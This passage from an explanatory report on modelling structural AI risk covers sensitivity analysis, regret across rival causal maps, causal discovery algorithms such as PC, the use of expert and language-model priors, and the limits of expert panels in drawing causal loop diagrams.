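5. It repeats this with new strengths, 100 times by default, and compares the interventions across all the runs.

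The output is a range of effects for each intervention. If one intervention nearly always outperforms another, the arrows and signs are enough to rank them. If their ranges overlap heavily, ranking them requires more information about the strengths of the links. Extra runs will not narrow the ranges, because they come from ignorance about the system.

For example, suppose one policy affects incidents through a single arrow and another through a chain of two, and each arrow's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The effect of the two-arrow policy is the product of its two strengths, and it is the larger effect in 25 percent of runs. If research shows that both strengths in the chain are between 0.8 and 1, that share rises to 81 percent. The user can enter such a range for any arrow.

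The example also shows that the method keeps some of the bias towards short paths, because each extra arrow with a strength below 1 weakens the effect. Unlike betweenness or closeness, the method accounts for signs, loops and parallel paths, and evidence can overturn the bias. If the maximum strength is too high, reinforcing loops can push factors to impossible values.

The method's developers compared it with a model fitted to data and built from the same diagram and labels. The method agreed with that model more closely than centrality did. It also helped separate interventions near the top of the ranking from those near the bottom, which is a more modest result than finding the best one. Both models used the same arrows, so their agreement can't show whether the experts left one out.

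Research on Alzheimer's disease shows that the choice of method can change which factors look like leverage points. *Mapping the multicausality of Alzheimer’s disease through group model building* uses a causal loop diagram and suggests social relationships and physical activity as promising leverage points because of their high centrality. According to *Disentangling Multicausality*, 15 experts contributed to the diagram, and researchers later turned it into a simulation. *Simulating the multicausality of Alzheimer's disease with system dynamics* describes that simulation, which has 33 factors and 148 links and uses data from two studies. In the simulation, better sleep and fewer depressive symptoms had the largest effects on cognitive decline.

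The simulation may also be wrong. Its developers tested its rankings against findings from other research, and it got 34 of 44 statements from observational studies right (77 percent) and 7 of 9 from randomised trials (78 percent). Trials are the stronger evidence about interventions, but they supplied only nine of the statements.

### Sensitivity analysis

A *sensitivity analysis* changes a model's inputs and records how much the result changes. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. In the capacity-limiter model, where capacity starts at 1 and would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year without a limiter, one can raise the limiter's response rate b by 0.1 from two different starting points:

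| Change in b | Capacity in year 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.30 to 2.13 | 6 to 3.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.78 to 1.70 | 2 to 1.83 |

The same increase lowers the ceiling by 2.5 in one case and by only about 0.17, roughly 15 times less, in the other. Leverage therefore depends on the system's current state. A country whose regulator barely keeps up with AI would gain far more from a faster response than a country whose regulator is already well ahead. This pattern doesn't hold when b is below 0.5, because raising b from 0.3 to 0.4 slows growth but creates no ceiling.

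The date of the evaluation also matters. By year 3, the increase from 0.6 to 0.7 has reduced capacity by only 0.17, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the policy had failed.

We can compare different interventions in the same way. With b at 0.6, cutting the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the ceiling from 6 to 3, a slightly larger drop than raising b to 0.7 would produce. If slowing growth by 0.1 takes twice as much effort as speeding up the regulator by 0.1, the regulator is the better leverage point.

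A modeller who changes one input at a time will miss interactions, such as a stronger response that makes the swings in capacity worse because it comes late. To find these, the modeller has to vary several inputs together, usually by drawing them at random from plausible ranges, and check which ones account for most of the variation in the outcome.

The AI Safety Camp team had not yet run this kind of test when it named the speed and transparency of incident response as high-leverage variables. In the earlier example, where b would be 1 without losses, removing one of the five lossy steps between an incident and a law was not enough to create a ceiling. If b would be 2 without losses, the five steps reduce it to 0.66, and removing one lowers the ceiling from 4.2 to 2.6. Whether removing a single step is worthwhile therefore depends on what b would be without losses, which nobody has measured.

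Even a ranking of leverage points estimated from data can be unreliable. *SymPerturb converts symptom-network structure into testable intervention priorities* (2026) ranks psychological symptoms as treatment targets by simulating a change in each. In simulation tests with samples of 250, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.88, and sometimes only one of the true top five appeared in the estimated top five. Few maps of AI risk are based on even 250 comparable observations, so it would be safer to sort interventions into groups, such as "probably strong" and "probably weak", than to report a numbered list.

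### Trying the intervention on rival maps

Sensitivity analysis usually keeps the arrows fixed, although experts often disagree about them. In the Bayesian race example, a map in which race pressure weakens testing fits the data exactly as well as one in which weak testing raises race pressure. A law on testing might also bind only domestic companies and leave all of them under high pressure. The table gives the probability of an incident in the first year on each map.

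| Map | No policy | Enforce good testing | Remove race pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure weakens testing | 0.208 | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| Weak testing raises race pressure | 0.208 | 0.049 | 0.110 |
| Race pressure weakens testing, and the law leaves every company under high pressure | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

Both policies reduce incidents on all three maps, so a government could justify either without settling the dispute, but which one is better depends on the map. One way to choose is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best available policy on each map, which decision theorists call *regret*, and pick the policy whose largest regret is smaller. The largest regret is 0.044 for enforcing testing, on the last map, and 0.061 for removing race pressure, on the second. A cautious government would therefore enforce testing, unless it had good reason to think the second map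 was wrong.

Some proposals are less robust. A government takeover of the leading AI companies would probably look useful on a map centred on commercial racing, because it could end the race between them. But on a map of how a leader might use AI to seize power, it would put the most capable systems within that leader's reach. A takeover would also work only if AI development were concentrated enough for a government to take control of it. People who propose an intervention usually have one map in mind, so it makes sense to ask someone with a different map to evaluate it.

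Agreement between maps is weak evidence if the same few people drew them all. The three maps above share three factors, and all leave out the foreign developers who might gain customers if domestic testing became slower.

### Who could carry it out

*Human Health and Climate Change* defines a leverage point as a place where a small change has major effects and where communities are likely to be willing and able to make that change. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* warns that system dynamics work can produce models that are not feasible to act on.

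Analysts can include part of this in the calculation by multiplying a factor's effect per unit by the number of units somebody can actually move it. If each extra week of testing prevents two incidents and a regulator can add three weeks, the policy prevents six incidents. If each extra point of trust between rival governments would prevent ten incidents, but diplomats can add only a tenth of a point, their work prevents one. In D2D, users can enter the change they consider achievable for each intervention, which keeps a factor with a large effect per unit from rising to the top of the ranking when nobody can change it.

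A comparison of leverage points should also include each one's chance of success. In the model of AI labs that share the danger of a catastrophe, compulsory safety spending lowered the risk from racing by 21.4 percentage points, and coordination lowered it by 70.9. One government could impose the spending rule on the labs in its own country, but coordination needs the agreement of competitors and perhaps of hostile states. If both took the same effort and the spending rule were certain to pass, coordination would need more than about a 30 percent chance of success to be the better goal.

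Willingness is harder to quantify, because the people who control a factor may benefit from leaving it alone. For example, an AI developer's managers could lengthen its safety tests next week without any new law, but they expect to lose customers if they do. Naming "time spent testing" as a leverage point does not give them a reason to change it.

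## Combining expert maps with causal discovery from data

The same data can fit rival maps that rank policies differently, as happened in the Bayesian race example. *Causal discovery* uses algorithms to infer which causal diagrams are compatible with data, so a panel can check some of its arrows against measurements. No amount of data will settle the other arrows, and there isn't much data yet on structural risk from AI.

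### Three diagrams that fit the same data

In this invented example, researchers have records for 1,000 company-years, each covering one AI developer for one year.

| Race pressure | Testing | Company-years | Company-years with a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 400 | 160 |
| High | Good | 100 | 10 |
| Low | Weak | 100 | 40 |
| Low | Good | 400 | 40 |

Incidents happen in 34 percent of the years with high pressure and 16 percent of the years with low pressure. But when testing is weak, the figure is 40 percent whether pressure is high or low, and when testing is good, it is 10 percent either way. Race pressure and incidents are therefore *conditionally independent* given testing, which means that if you already know how well a company tested, knowing its race pressure tells you nothing more about incidents.

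Three different diagrams imply this pattern:

- **Chain:** race pressure → weak testing → incidents. Companies in a hurry test less, and faults get through.
- **Fork:** race pressure ← weak testing → incidents. Weak testing allows early releases, which provoke rivals, and it also lets faults through.
- **Reversed chain:** race pressure ← weak testing ← incidents. Companies move testers from new models to repairing old ones, and the hasty releases that follow provoke rivals.

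With suitable probabilities, each diagram reproduces the table exactly, so another million company-years would not help anyone choose between them. The choice matters, because the diagrams disagree about what a policy would do:

| Diagram | Incidents if a policy removes race pressure | Incidents if a law enforces good testing | Companies under high pressure after that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 16% | 10% | 50% |
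| Fork | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Reversed chain | 25% | 25% | 20% |

Without any policy, incidents happen in 25 percent of company-years, so removing race pressure has no effect on incidents in two of the three diagrams. Ni (2026) makes the same point with linear equations in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. The first factor's effect on the last is the product of the two links' strengths in the chain, and zero in the fork and the reversed chain.

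A fourth diagram, race pressure → testing ← incidents, is a *collider*, meaning that two arrows meet at one factor, and it implies a different pattern. Suppose pressure makes companies test less and incidents lead them to test more. Pressure and incidents would then be unrelated overall but related among companies that test well, because a company that tests well despite high pressure has probably had a recent incident. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that a collider can be identified from observations alone, while chains and forks share one *Markov equivalence class*, a set of diagrams that imply the same independences.

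### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour gave their first initials to the PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods of causal discovery. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on four factors. In an AI version of their example, race pressure and a shortage of testers both weaken testing, and weak testing causes incidents. The algorithm has only the data and proceeds as follows:

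1. It links every pair of factors, without arrowheads, which makes six links.
2. It removes the link between any two factors that are independent. Race pressure and the shortage of testers are unrelated, so their link disappears.
3. It removes the link between two factors that are independent given a third, then given two others, and so on. Given testing, neither pressure nor the shortage carries information about incidents, so two more links disappear. The remaining three all connect to testing.
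4. It looks for colliders. Pressure and the shortage were independent before the algorithm took testing into account. In a chain or a fork they would have been related, so both arrows must point into testing.
5. It orients the remaining link so as not to create another collider. An arrow from incidents into testing would make pressure and incidents unrelated overall, which they are not. The arrow must run from testing to incidents.

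With only three of these factors, the algorithm could not orient a single arrow. Adding a second cause of weak testing, unrelated to the first, lets it recover the whole diagram. People who plan to collect data on a disputed arrow could therefore also find and measure another cause of the same effect.

The result is guaranteed only under several assumptions, and each could easily fail for AI.

The basic method assumes **no hidden common causes**. Suppose an investment boom raises race pressure and separately shortens testing, because companies move testers to product work. If nobody records the boom, each extra point of pressure might appear to cut testing by half a week when the true effect is a quarter of a week. Pressure and incidents would still be independent given testing, so that pattern would not reveal the hidden cause. An extension, the FCI algorithm, allows for hidden causes but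 leaves more relationships undecided. With the three-factor data, it could not establish that either pressure or testing affects the other, since a hidden cause of both would fit the data equally well.

**No loops.** The basic algorithm cannot return a diagram with feedback.

**Effects must not cancel out**, an assumption researchers call *faithfulness*. A testing law that binds only domestic companies can lengthen their tests directly but also shorten them through race pressure. If the two effects were equal, the law and testing time would look unrelated, and the algorithm would remove the link between them. Balancing loops tend to produce this problem. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, so the heater's output barely correlates with the temperature. According to *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (2012), nobody can test faithfulness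 in general from the data, and if it fails, the inferred diagram may be far from the true one.

**The algorithm needs enough data.** With 40 company-years instead of 1,000, half of them under high pressure, a standard statistical test would detect the link between pressure and incidents only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 180 company-years. If the test misses this link but finds the other two, the algorithm draws testing as a collider, with an arrow running the wrong way, from incidents to testing. Glymour and colleagues note that methods like this generally don't provide error probabilities for a given sample size.

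Stronger assumptions make it possible to orient more arrows. One method that Ni reviews assumes that effects are linear and that the random variation in each factor does not follow a bell curve. If pressure shortens tests, the variation in testing time that pressure doesn't explain is unrelated to pressure. If the calculation instead treats testing time as the cause, the variation in pressure that testing time doesn't explain still depends on testing time, though ordinary correlation can't detect this. This difference is enough to distinguish a chain from a fork. The method needs measured quantities, not yes-or-no records, and when the variation is close to a bell curve, a small sample contains little evidence of direction.

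### Time series and feedback

Dates help orient arrows, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Analysts can make a copy of each factor for each period, as in a dynamic Bayesian network, and run the PC algorithm on the copies. *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples* (2025) describes this extension of the algorithm.

Causal discovery from time series usually requires the same assumptions as a dynamic Bayesian network, with fixed links and time steps shorter than the quickest reaction. In annual data, a rival's response after three months appears in the same row as the provocation, so the order is lost. Finance is a more suitable field because ten years of daily prices provide about 2,500 observations, while an annual AI index provides ten over the same period. Ni mentions a study that looked for links among currency, share and bond markets in Japan and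 the United States.

Other methods do not need dated observations. They treat each observation as a system whose feedback has already settled. Suppose two developers each speed up by 0.5 units for every unit the other speeds up, and random influences affect both equally. A simple regression of one developer's speed on the other's would give 0.8, because it mixes the two directions of influence. If a regulator set one developer's speed, the other's would change by 0.5 for each unit of change in the first.

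Algorithms designed for feedback can avoid this error but often leave several loop structures possible. In linear systems whose variation isn't bell-shaped, Ni reports that requiring the system to be stable leaves one candidate, provided that the loops do not overlap. The loops in the race diagram do overlap, because all three pass through testing time. Choosing between the candidates then takes more information, such as an *instrument*, an outside influence known to act directly on only one factor in the system. Because the loops share testing time, a single instrument there could be enough if there were no hidden common causes. A government scheme that trained more testers might work, as long as it affected pressure, incidents and regulation only through testing.

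Data from a settled system also do not show how it settled. Ni shows that factors can adjust at different speeds and still produce the same final distribution. In the capacity-limiter model, the length of a delay determined whether swings faded or grew, so a modeller would have to get the delays from another source.

Naugle and colleagues think system dynamics has put too little effort into causality, given that its models consist of causal claims. They suggest that the field investigate causal discovery, including methods that allow feedback loops. They also warn that the causal structure of a real system may change. This would be a serious problem for mapping AI risks, even with a long record of data.

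### Four ways to combine experts and data

Experts can forbid or require arrows before the search begins. In the three-factor example, an expert may know that every recorded incident involved a model that the company had tested earlier that year. This rules out an arrow from incidents to testing, and therefore the reversed chain. A testing law cuts incidents to 10 percent in both remaining diagrams, so a government considering only that law needs no further information. A government that wants to reduce race pressure still has to choose between the chain and the fork. If managers set their test schedules after learning rivals' release dates, the panel could require an arrow from pressure to testing, which leaves only the chain.

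A less rigid approach turns the experts' confidence into a *prior*, a probability for each diagram before anyone looks at the data. Suppose a panel gives the chain 50 percent, the fork 20, the reversed chain 10 and the collider 20. The 1,000 company-years effectively rule out the collider. The other three fit the data equally well, so their probabilities stay in the same proportions and rise to 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent. Removing race pressure prevents incidents in 9 percent of company-years if the chain is right and in none otherwise, so the expected reduction is about 5.6 percentage points.

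The main advantage of a prior over a hard constraint is that data can override it. According to *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (2023), a wrong hard constraint rules out the fully correct diagram and may also distort links elsewhere. But data could correct only this panel's belief about the collider. If the fork is true, the chain will still rank first however much data is collected.

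A panel can also finish its map first and then use data to test the independences that the map implies. The chain implies that pressure gives no information about incidents among companies that test equally well. In the earlier Bayesian example, pressure did give information, because hurried companies also monitored their products less after release, so this test would show that the panel's map lacked an arrow or a factor. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since the fork and the reversed chain would pass too. A map without loops that links every pair of factors implies no independences, so panels that include every plausible arrow lose this check. A map with loops needs different rules for working out its independences, or a separate copy of each factor for each point in time.

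The last option is to run the algorithm first and ask experts to choose among the diagrams it does not rule out. They then only have to decide which of pressure and testing affects the other, not whether the two are linked.

Researchers can use more than one of these approaches in a single study. Uleman, Luijten and colleagues, in *Triangulation for causal loop diagrams*, build maps of health problems from a group of experts, a literature review and causal discovery. For structural risk, testing a finished map is probably the best place to start, because researchers can begin with one disputed arrow, whereas searching the data for causal links requires good data on every factor at once.

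### How much expert knowledge helps

Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021), in *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, tested how much expert constraints help algorithms recover six published networks of 8 to 109 factors. They generated between 100 and a million artificial observations from each network, gave four algorithms some correct information about it, and compared the results with the original diagram. Requiring true arrows improved accuracy most, and far more than forbidding false ones, either directly or by ordering the factors in time.

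Forbidding a missing link usually changes less in a large network than in the three-factor example, where forbidding one arrow eliminated a whole diagram. In a large network, an algorithm would never have drawn most of the missing links anyway. One of the six networks, a model for monitoring hospital patients, has 46 links and 620 unlinked pairs. Forbidding 23 of the unlinked pairs at random will usually change little. Experts' time is better spent on links whose direction the data cannot determine.

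Constantinou and colleagues took every constraint from the true diagram, so their simulated experts never made a mistake. *Causal discovery using dynamically requested knowledge* (2023) added random errors. It measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an algorithm misses true arrows or adds false ones. Required arrows still raised F1 by 0.041 when only half of them were correct. One likely reason is that true links are rare. In the hospital network, a randomly chosen pair of variables has a 7 percent chance of being linked, so an expert who is right half the time does much better than chance.

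In simulations with experts who were right two-thirds of the time, asking about directions during the search improved F1 ten times as much as having the experts order the factors beforehand. However, the simulated errors were random, and random errors do less harm than those of a real panel, whose members may all have learned the same mistaken theory. The simulations support asking experts specific questions as the search proceeds, but they don't show how much a panel on AI risk would improve a map.

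### Whether the data on structural risk suffice

At the start of the race example, detecting a fairly large effect took about 180 company-years of data. Five leading developers would need 36 years to produce that much data, even if each year were independent of the last. But a company's race pressure this year probably resembles last year's, and one surprising release can raise the pressure on all five at once.

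The meaning of the factors also changes. Six months of testing a chatbot is not comparable to six months of testing a system of autonomous agents. Large datasets of AI risk incidents from the news, such as *RiskNet* (2026), could supply incident counts, a factor that most maps need. But the number of reported incidents can rise because journalists have become more interested, and the same publicity may prompt new regulation. Without data on publicity, an algorithm might then draw an arrow from incidents to regulation where no causal link exists.

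Kilian proposes a structural risk index that would bring some of the scattered data together. It has four dimensions, each with two variables:

| Dimension | Variables |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | How fast AI advances; how widely it spreads |
| Integration | Commercial use; military use |
| AI policy | Progress in adopting good policies; failure or refusal to do so |
| Dependence | Individuals' reliance on AI; organisations' reliance on AI |

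The sources would include the OECD, Stanford's AI Index, the United Nations and press reports. Experts would turn qualitative material into scores, and analysts would put every variable on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, then calculate a total for a country, an organisation or the world. Kilian compares this approach to the indices that companies use to judge political risk, and intends it for monitoring, comparing countries and setting up simulations.

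It would be much less useful for causal discovery. Analysts cannot tell from a single total how its components affect each other, so they would need the eight variables separately. Some of these overlap. Kilian acknowledges that organisational dependence is quite similar to integration, and if both drew on the same reports of business use, they would rise together without either causing the other. Military use and policy progress could both rise in the data only because the press covered AI more. The common scale could also cause errors in methods that infer causal direction from how much each variable varies. Ni warns that rescaling a variable can destroy the assumption these methods depend on.

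The index also leaves out much of what people want to map, including race pressure, safety testing and incidents. Kilian names trust as one of the three drivers of structural risk, but lists measures of trust between allies only as a desirable addition. If the experts who drew a map also scored the press reports, their beliefs about the arrows could influence the data meant to test those beliefs. Publishing the raw values and having different people do the scoring would remove two of these problems, but the record would still be short.

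A policy that starts in one place before another may be more informative than a long series of passive observations. If one country enforces good testing and a similar country does not, each diagram in the three-factor example predicts a different result. If the chain is right, incidents fall and pressure stays the same. If the fork is right, both fall, and if the reversed chain is right, only pressure falls. Real countries differ in other ways, and companies may change their behaviour before a law takes effect, so one comparison would not be conclusive. It would still provide some evidence about which diagram is right, which the 1,000 company-years of data could not. Governments that plan a testing law could prepare for such a comparison by recording race pressure, testing time and incidents for a few years beforehand.

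### Extracting causal claims from text

Tools that build causal maps from text find sentences in which somebody claims that one thing causes another, and the claim may be wrong. Causal discovery algorithms such as PC instead analyse measurements of the factors. Text is still an attractive source because there are far more documents about AI risk than measurements of it.

White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025) describe a procedure for ChatGPT in *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs from texts*. The user gives it one document at a time, asks for a list of causes and effects, checks the list against the source and imports it into mapping software. They describe the result as preliminary and expect errors and omissions. From a paper on electric vehicles, ChatGPT produced 109 factor names. They removed 24, of which five were wrong and 19 were duplicates.

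The finished map has 85 factors and 83 links. Connecting 85 factors takes at least 84 links, so the map must be in at least two separate pieces, plus one more for every loop it contains. A list of cause-and-effect pairs from one paper may therefore contain little of the feedback that systems mappers want to study. White and Barbrook-Johnson did not test whether language models can find feedback loops or distinguish causation from correlation, and left both questions to future research.

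Building a map from many documents introduces another distortion. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps*, applied text mining to journal papers on policies for reducing carbon emissions from electricity, and compared the result with a related stakeholder exercise. The factors were familiar and the individual links made sense, but the structure of the map reflected how much attention researchers had paid to each topic. Too many links also ran directly from a policy to its outcome, without the steps in between. On a map of AI risk made this way, race pressure might have the most arrows because many people write about it, and anyone using centrality to look for leverage points would be measuring the topic's popularity.

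A 2025 validation study in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology* had a more modest goal. According to Causal Map (2025), the researchers used language models as "low-level" assistants to find and summarise causal claims in texts such as interview transcripts, and found the results encouraging. They estimated how strong the evidence was for each causal link, but did not try to model the system or estimate how strong the link itself was.

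Even that requires care about where the claims come from. Three outlets carried the story of OpenAI's shorter safety tests, but two of them were repeating the Financial Times. A program could count this one report as three pieces of evidence for an arrow from competition to testing time. A useful tool would record the original source of every claim and count repeated reports of it only once.

Software can at least reduce the labour. Newberry and Carhart (2023), in *Constructing causal loop diagrams from large interview data sets*, found that partly automated methods saved some time when working with 123 interviews about urban development. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, gave language models 53 tests on producing causal loop diagrams from text. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 47, including all 24 that asked for a full diagram of a described system. None of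 the ranked models passed all three tests of causal reasoning, which include tasks such as separating direct effects from feedback. Three tests are too few to support a firm conclusion, and companies have since released stronger models. A model passes when its diagram matches the reference diagram for the passage, so even a perfect score would not show that the passage was true.

### Language models as a source of priors

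Researchers can also ask a language model to propose arrows from its general knowledge, and treat its answers as a prior. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, tried this on 26 published networks with 8 to 70 factors. They asked three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI how likely each link was and which way it pointed. Separately, they ran three discovery algorithms on artificial data generated from the same networks. They then averaged the two sets of results for each pair of factors, giving them equal weight.

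| Source | True links found | Directions correct among those found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery algorithms | 80% | 77% | 0.66 |
| Language models | 60% | 96% | 0.57 |
| Both combined | 82% | | 0.76 |

The combination scored higher than either source alone on 22 of the 26 networks. This makes sense, because data can show that two factors are related but often not which one is the cause, while anyone who knows what the words mean can guess that rain affects crops and not the reverse. The language models' most common mistakes were also understandable. Of the false arrows they proposed, 31 percent skipped an intermediate factor, as people who draw maps often do, and 30 percent joined two factors that shared a cause.

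The method is still limited by the data. If the discovery algorithms leave a link without a direction and the language models favour one direction by 60 to 40, the combined diagram takes that direction because no other source indicates one. The arrow's direction then looks like a joint finding, although it comes entirely from the language models. The method also cannot represent a hidden common cause, and it rejects any arrow that would complete a loop.

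The tests were easier than a study of structural risk would be. Most of the results come from 10,000 clean observations per network, with no missing factors. With 1,000 observations, the average F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The correct answers were themselves diagrams based on expert judgement or the literature. The 96 percent therefore shows that language models usually agree with experts about the direction of causal links, in fields where experts have already written down what they think.

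Language models may also have seen the test networks during training. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked a small OpenAI model to recite several standard networks. It reproduced a well-known one about lung disease almost perfectly, but matched only two of 15 links in another. Kitson and Constantinou renamed the factors to make recall harder, and found no evidence that the more recognisable networks benefited more from the combination. *DMCD* (2026), which has a language model draft a diagram from descriptions of the variables, also ran checks and concluded that the model relied on their meaning. These results make simple memorisation a less likely explanation, though Kitson and Constantinou still regard it as an important threat to their findings.

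Researchers disagree on how much weight to give language models. Kitson and Constantinou give them half the weight, while *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) gives them 35 percent when it resolves conflicts with the data. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) would give them no weight in deciding which arrows exist. The benchmark results suggest that this is too strict for everyday subjects, where the models usually get the direction of an arrow right.

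For structural risk, the stricter position is easier to defend. The experts dispute whether race pressure weakens testing or weak testing raises race pressure, and a language model probably trained on the same papers would add little independent evidence. Researchers who use such a prior could run the search once with it and once without, and mark every arrow that changes. Those arrows depend on the language model's output, and a panel could examine them one by one.

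## The limits of mapping led by people

When data cannot settle whether or how to draw an arrow, and a language model's opinion adds little, a panel of people has to decide. There is a serious case that panels cannot do this well. The argument is that people name few feedback loops and misjudge how quantities build up, the work grows too fast as a map gets larger, different panels draw different maps, AI changes before a project ends, and outsiders cannot read the result. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others, and some apply to machines as much as to people.

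### People name few feedback loops

The political scientist Robert Axelrod edited *Structure of Decision* (1976), a study of the causal maps implicit in policymakers' reasoning. Axelrod's group built the maps from documents and answers to open-ended questions, according to a review in the online archive of VVSOR (2020), the Dutch society for statistics and operations research. The maps contained hardly any loops. Policymakers listed many consequences of a policy but rarely mentioned one that in turn affected its cause.

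The material may partly explain this. Someone who argues for a policy starts with the policy and ends with its benefits, and has little reason to trace a path from the benefits back to the policy. VVSOR's reviewer notes that the method also assumed that politicians compare policies by adding up their consequences. Policymakers may therefore have known about loops that they had no reason to mention.

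However, knowing about a loop may not be enough. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a problem about a factory whose managers adjust production to keep inventory at a target. Students who received an extra phrase spelling out this balancing loop scored 43 percent on average, and the others scored 44.

Organisers can get more loops from participants by asking for them. Public Policy Design's *From systems maps to system stories* (2025) describes a workshop at the United Kingdom's environment department, where 36 officials with little or no knowledge of systems mapping arranged printed evidence cards into maps. By the end of the day they had identified both vicious and virtuous cycles. The SysRisk organisers instead asked their experts for cascades, and the experts mostly produced straight lines. Nobody knows,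 however, how many loops the officials missed.

### People misjudge accumulation and delay

In Booth Sweeney and Sterman's easiest task, students had to graph the amount of water in a bathtub that starts with 100 litres. Inflow exceeds outflow by 25 litres a second for four seconds, then outflow exceeds inflow by the same amount for four seconds, and the pattern repeats. The correct graph is a zigzag between 100 and 200 litres. The students, most of whom had technical degrees, averaged 77 percent, and nearly two-fifths got the amount gained or lost in each period wrong. When the inflow rose and fell gradually, the average score dropped to 48 percent. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the right equations but drew a curve that bore no relation to them.

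The factory problem added a delay. Orders jump from 10,000 to 11,000 items a week, but production takes four weeks to respond, so inventory falls by about 4,000. The factory then has to produce more than 11,000 a week for a while to rebuild it. Only 44 percent of the students drew this overshoot, and 89 percent drew a curve where the amount rebuilt did not match the amount lost.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested whether such mistakes come from difficulty reading graphs. They showed 173 graduate students how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and left (95 percent), but only 44 percent could say when the most people were inside, and 31 percent when the fewest were. The store is fullest in minute 13, after which more people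 leave than enter. The most common wrong answer was minute 8, when the number inside was rising fastest.

People who make this mistake assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, which Cronin and colleagues call the *correlation heuristic*. In the race example, someone relying on this heuristic would expect longer tests to reduce the rival's capability. When it kept rising, they might conclude that the longer tests had made no difference.

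Fischer and Degen object in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* that the earlier tasks all used graphs or long lists of numbers, which encourage people to pick out the highest figure. They gave 277 people problems in several formats, and most solved the ones put in words with few or no numbers. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* replicated the original finding with 400 participants, so it still holds for the original format.

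Fischer and Degen's result is encouraging for panels, which work mostly in words, and software can calculate the accumulation once a panel has identified the stocks and flows. But people can still make the mistake when they judge the output. The AI Safety Camp team rechecked implausible results, and a modeller who does the same but expects a stock to look like its flow could change a curve that was correct.

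### The work grows faster than the map

A map with 30 factors has 30 × 29 = 870 possible arrows. A panel that spent one minute on each would need 14.5 hours, or 59 hours for a map with 60 factors. The number of possible loops grows faster. Thirty factors allow 435 loops of two factors and 8,120 loops of three, and doubling the number of factors multiplies the number of three-factor loops by more than eight.

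In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) argues that the difficulty extends far beyond the number of arrows. Suppose computing hardware, regulation and the rate of AI progress can each be in one of ten states. That gives 1,000 combinations, but Pilditch counts 10¹²⁰ "possible worlds". The larger figure seems to include every rule that might connect the three factors. If each of the 100 joint states of hardware and regulation could lead to any of ten rates of progress, there are already 10¹⁰⁰ possible rules. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ worlds a second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to check all 10¹²⁰.

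This overstates the work, because nobody has to go through the rules one at a time. A Bayesian network with arrows from hardware and regulation to progress needs 918 probabilities, but an expert who assumes that better hardware always speeds up progress and stricter regulation always slows it down can build a rough model from only a few numbers. Pilditch accepts that shortcuts help, but points out that in general even approximate answers can take an infeasible amount of computing. People manage by making assumptions that rule out most of the possibilities, so a map's quality depends on whether those assumptions are right.

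Uncertainty also compounds. If a panel is 95 percent sure of each arrow and its errors are unrelated, a loop of five arrows has a 77 percent chance of being entirely correct, and a map of 30 arrows has a 21 percent chance. A map also omits any factors that nobody on the panel has thought of. Pilditch notes that even a panel that knew it was missing half the important factors could not simply halve its confidence, because the missing half might strengthen the conclusion or reverse it.

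Pilditch calls this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. More computing power does not remove it, so it limits AI systems as well as panels. Instead of looking for the best prediction, people can choose policies that work tolerably well in many possible futures, as in the earlier comparison of a testing law on three rival maps.

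### Different panels draw different maps

To test this premise directly, researchers would give the same question to several similar panels and compare their maps. Most of the available evidence on AI risk concerns individuals rather than panels. Meyer's two readers agreed far more on arrows than on probabilities, but they were mapping the same article, so they did not have to choose the factors themselves.

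People who judge a risk from their own knowledge can disagree widely. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked specialists which listed risks were systemic, meaning roughly that they could significantly affect society at large. For "griefbots", which imitate a dead relative, three specialists judged 53, 72 and 78 percent of the listed risks to be systemic. For a hypothetical app used to arrange assisted dying, the figures ranged from 58 to 92 percent. Specialists who differ this much over what counts as a systemic risk would probably put different factors on a map.

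Language models agree with each other more than people do. When three of the researchers sorted 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, their agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among three language models was 0.91. But models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Disagreement between panels can also help estimate how many factors they have all missed, which a single panel's list cannot do. Suppose two panels each list 20 factors and 10 appear on both lists. The second panel found half of what the first panel found, so if the panels worked independently, it probably found about half of all the relevant factors. That suggests a total of about 40, of which the two panels have named 30. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both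 panels overlook the same obscure factors, which is likely when everyone comes from the same profession.

### AI changes faster than a mapping project runs

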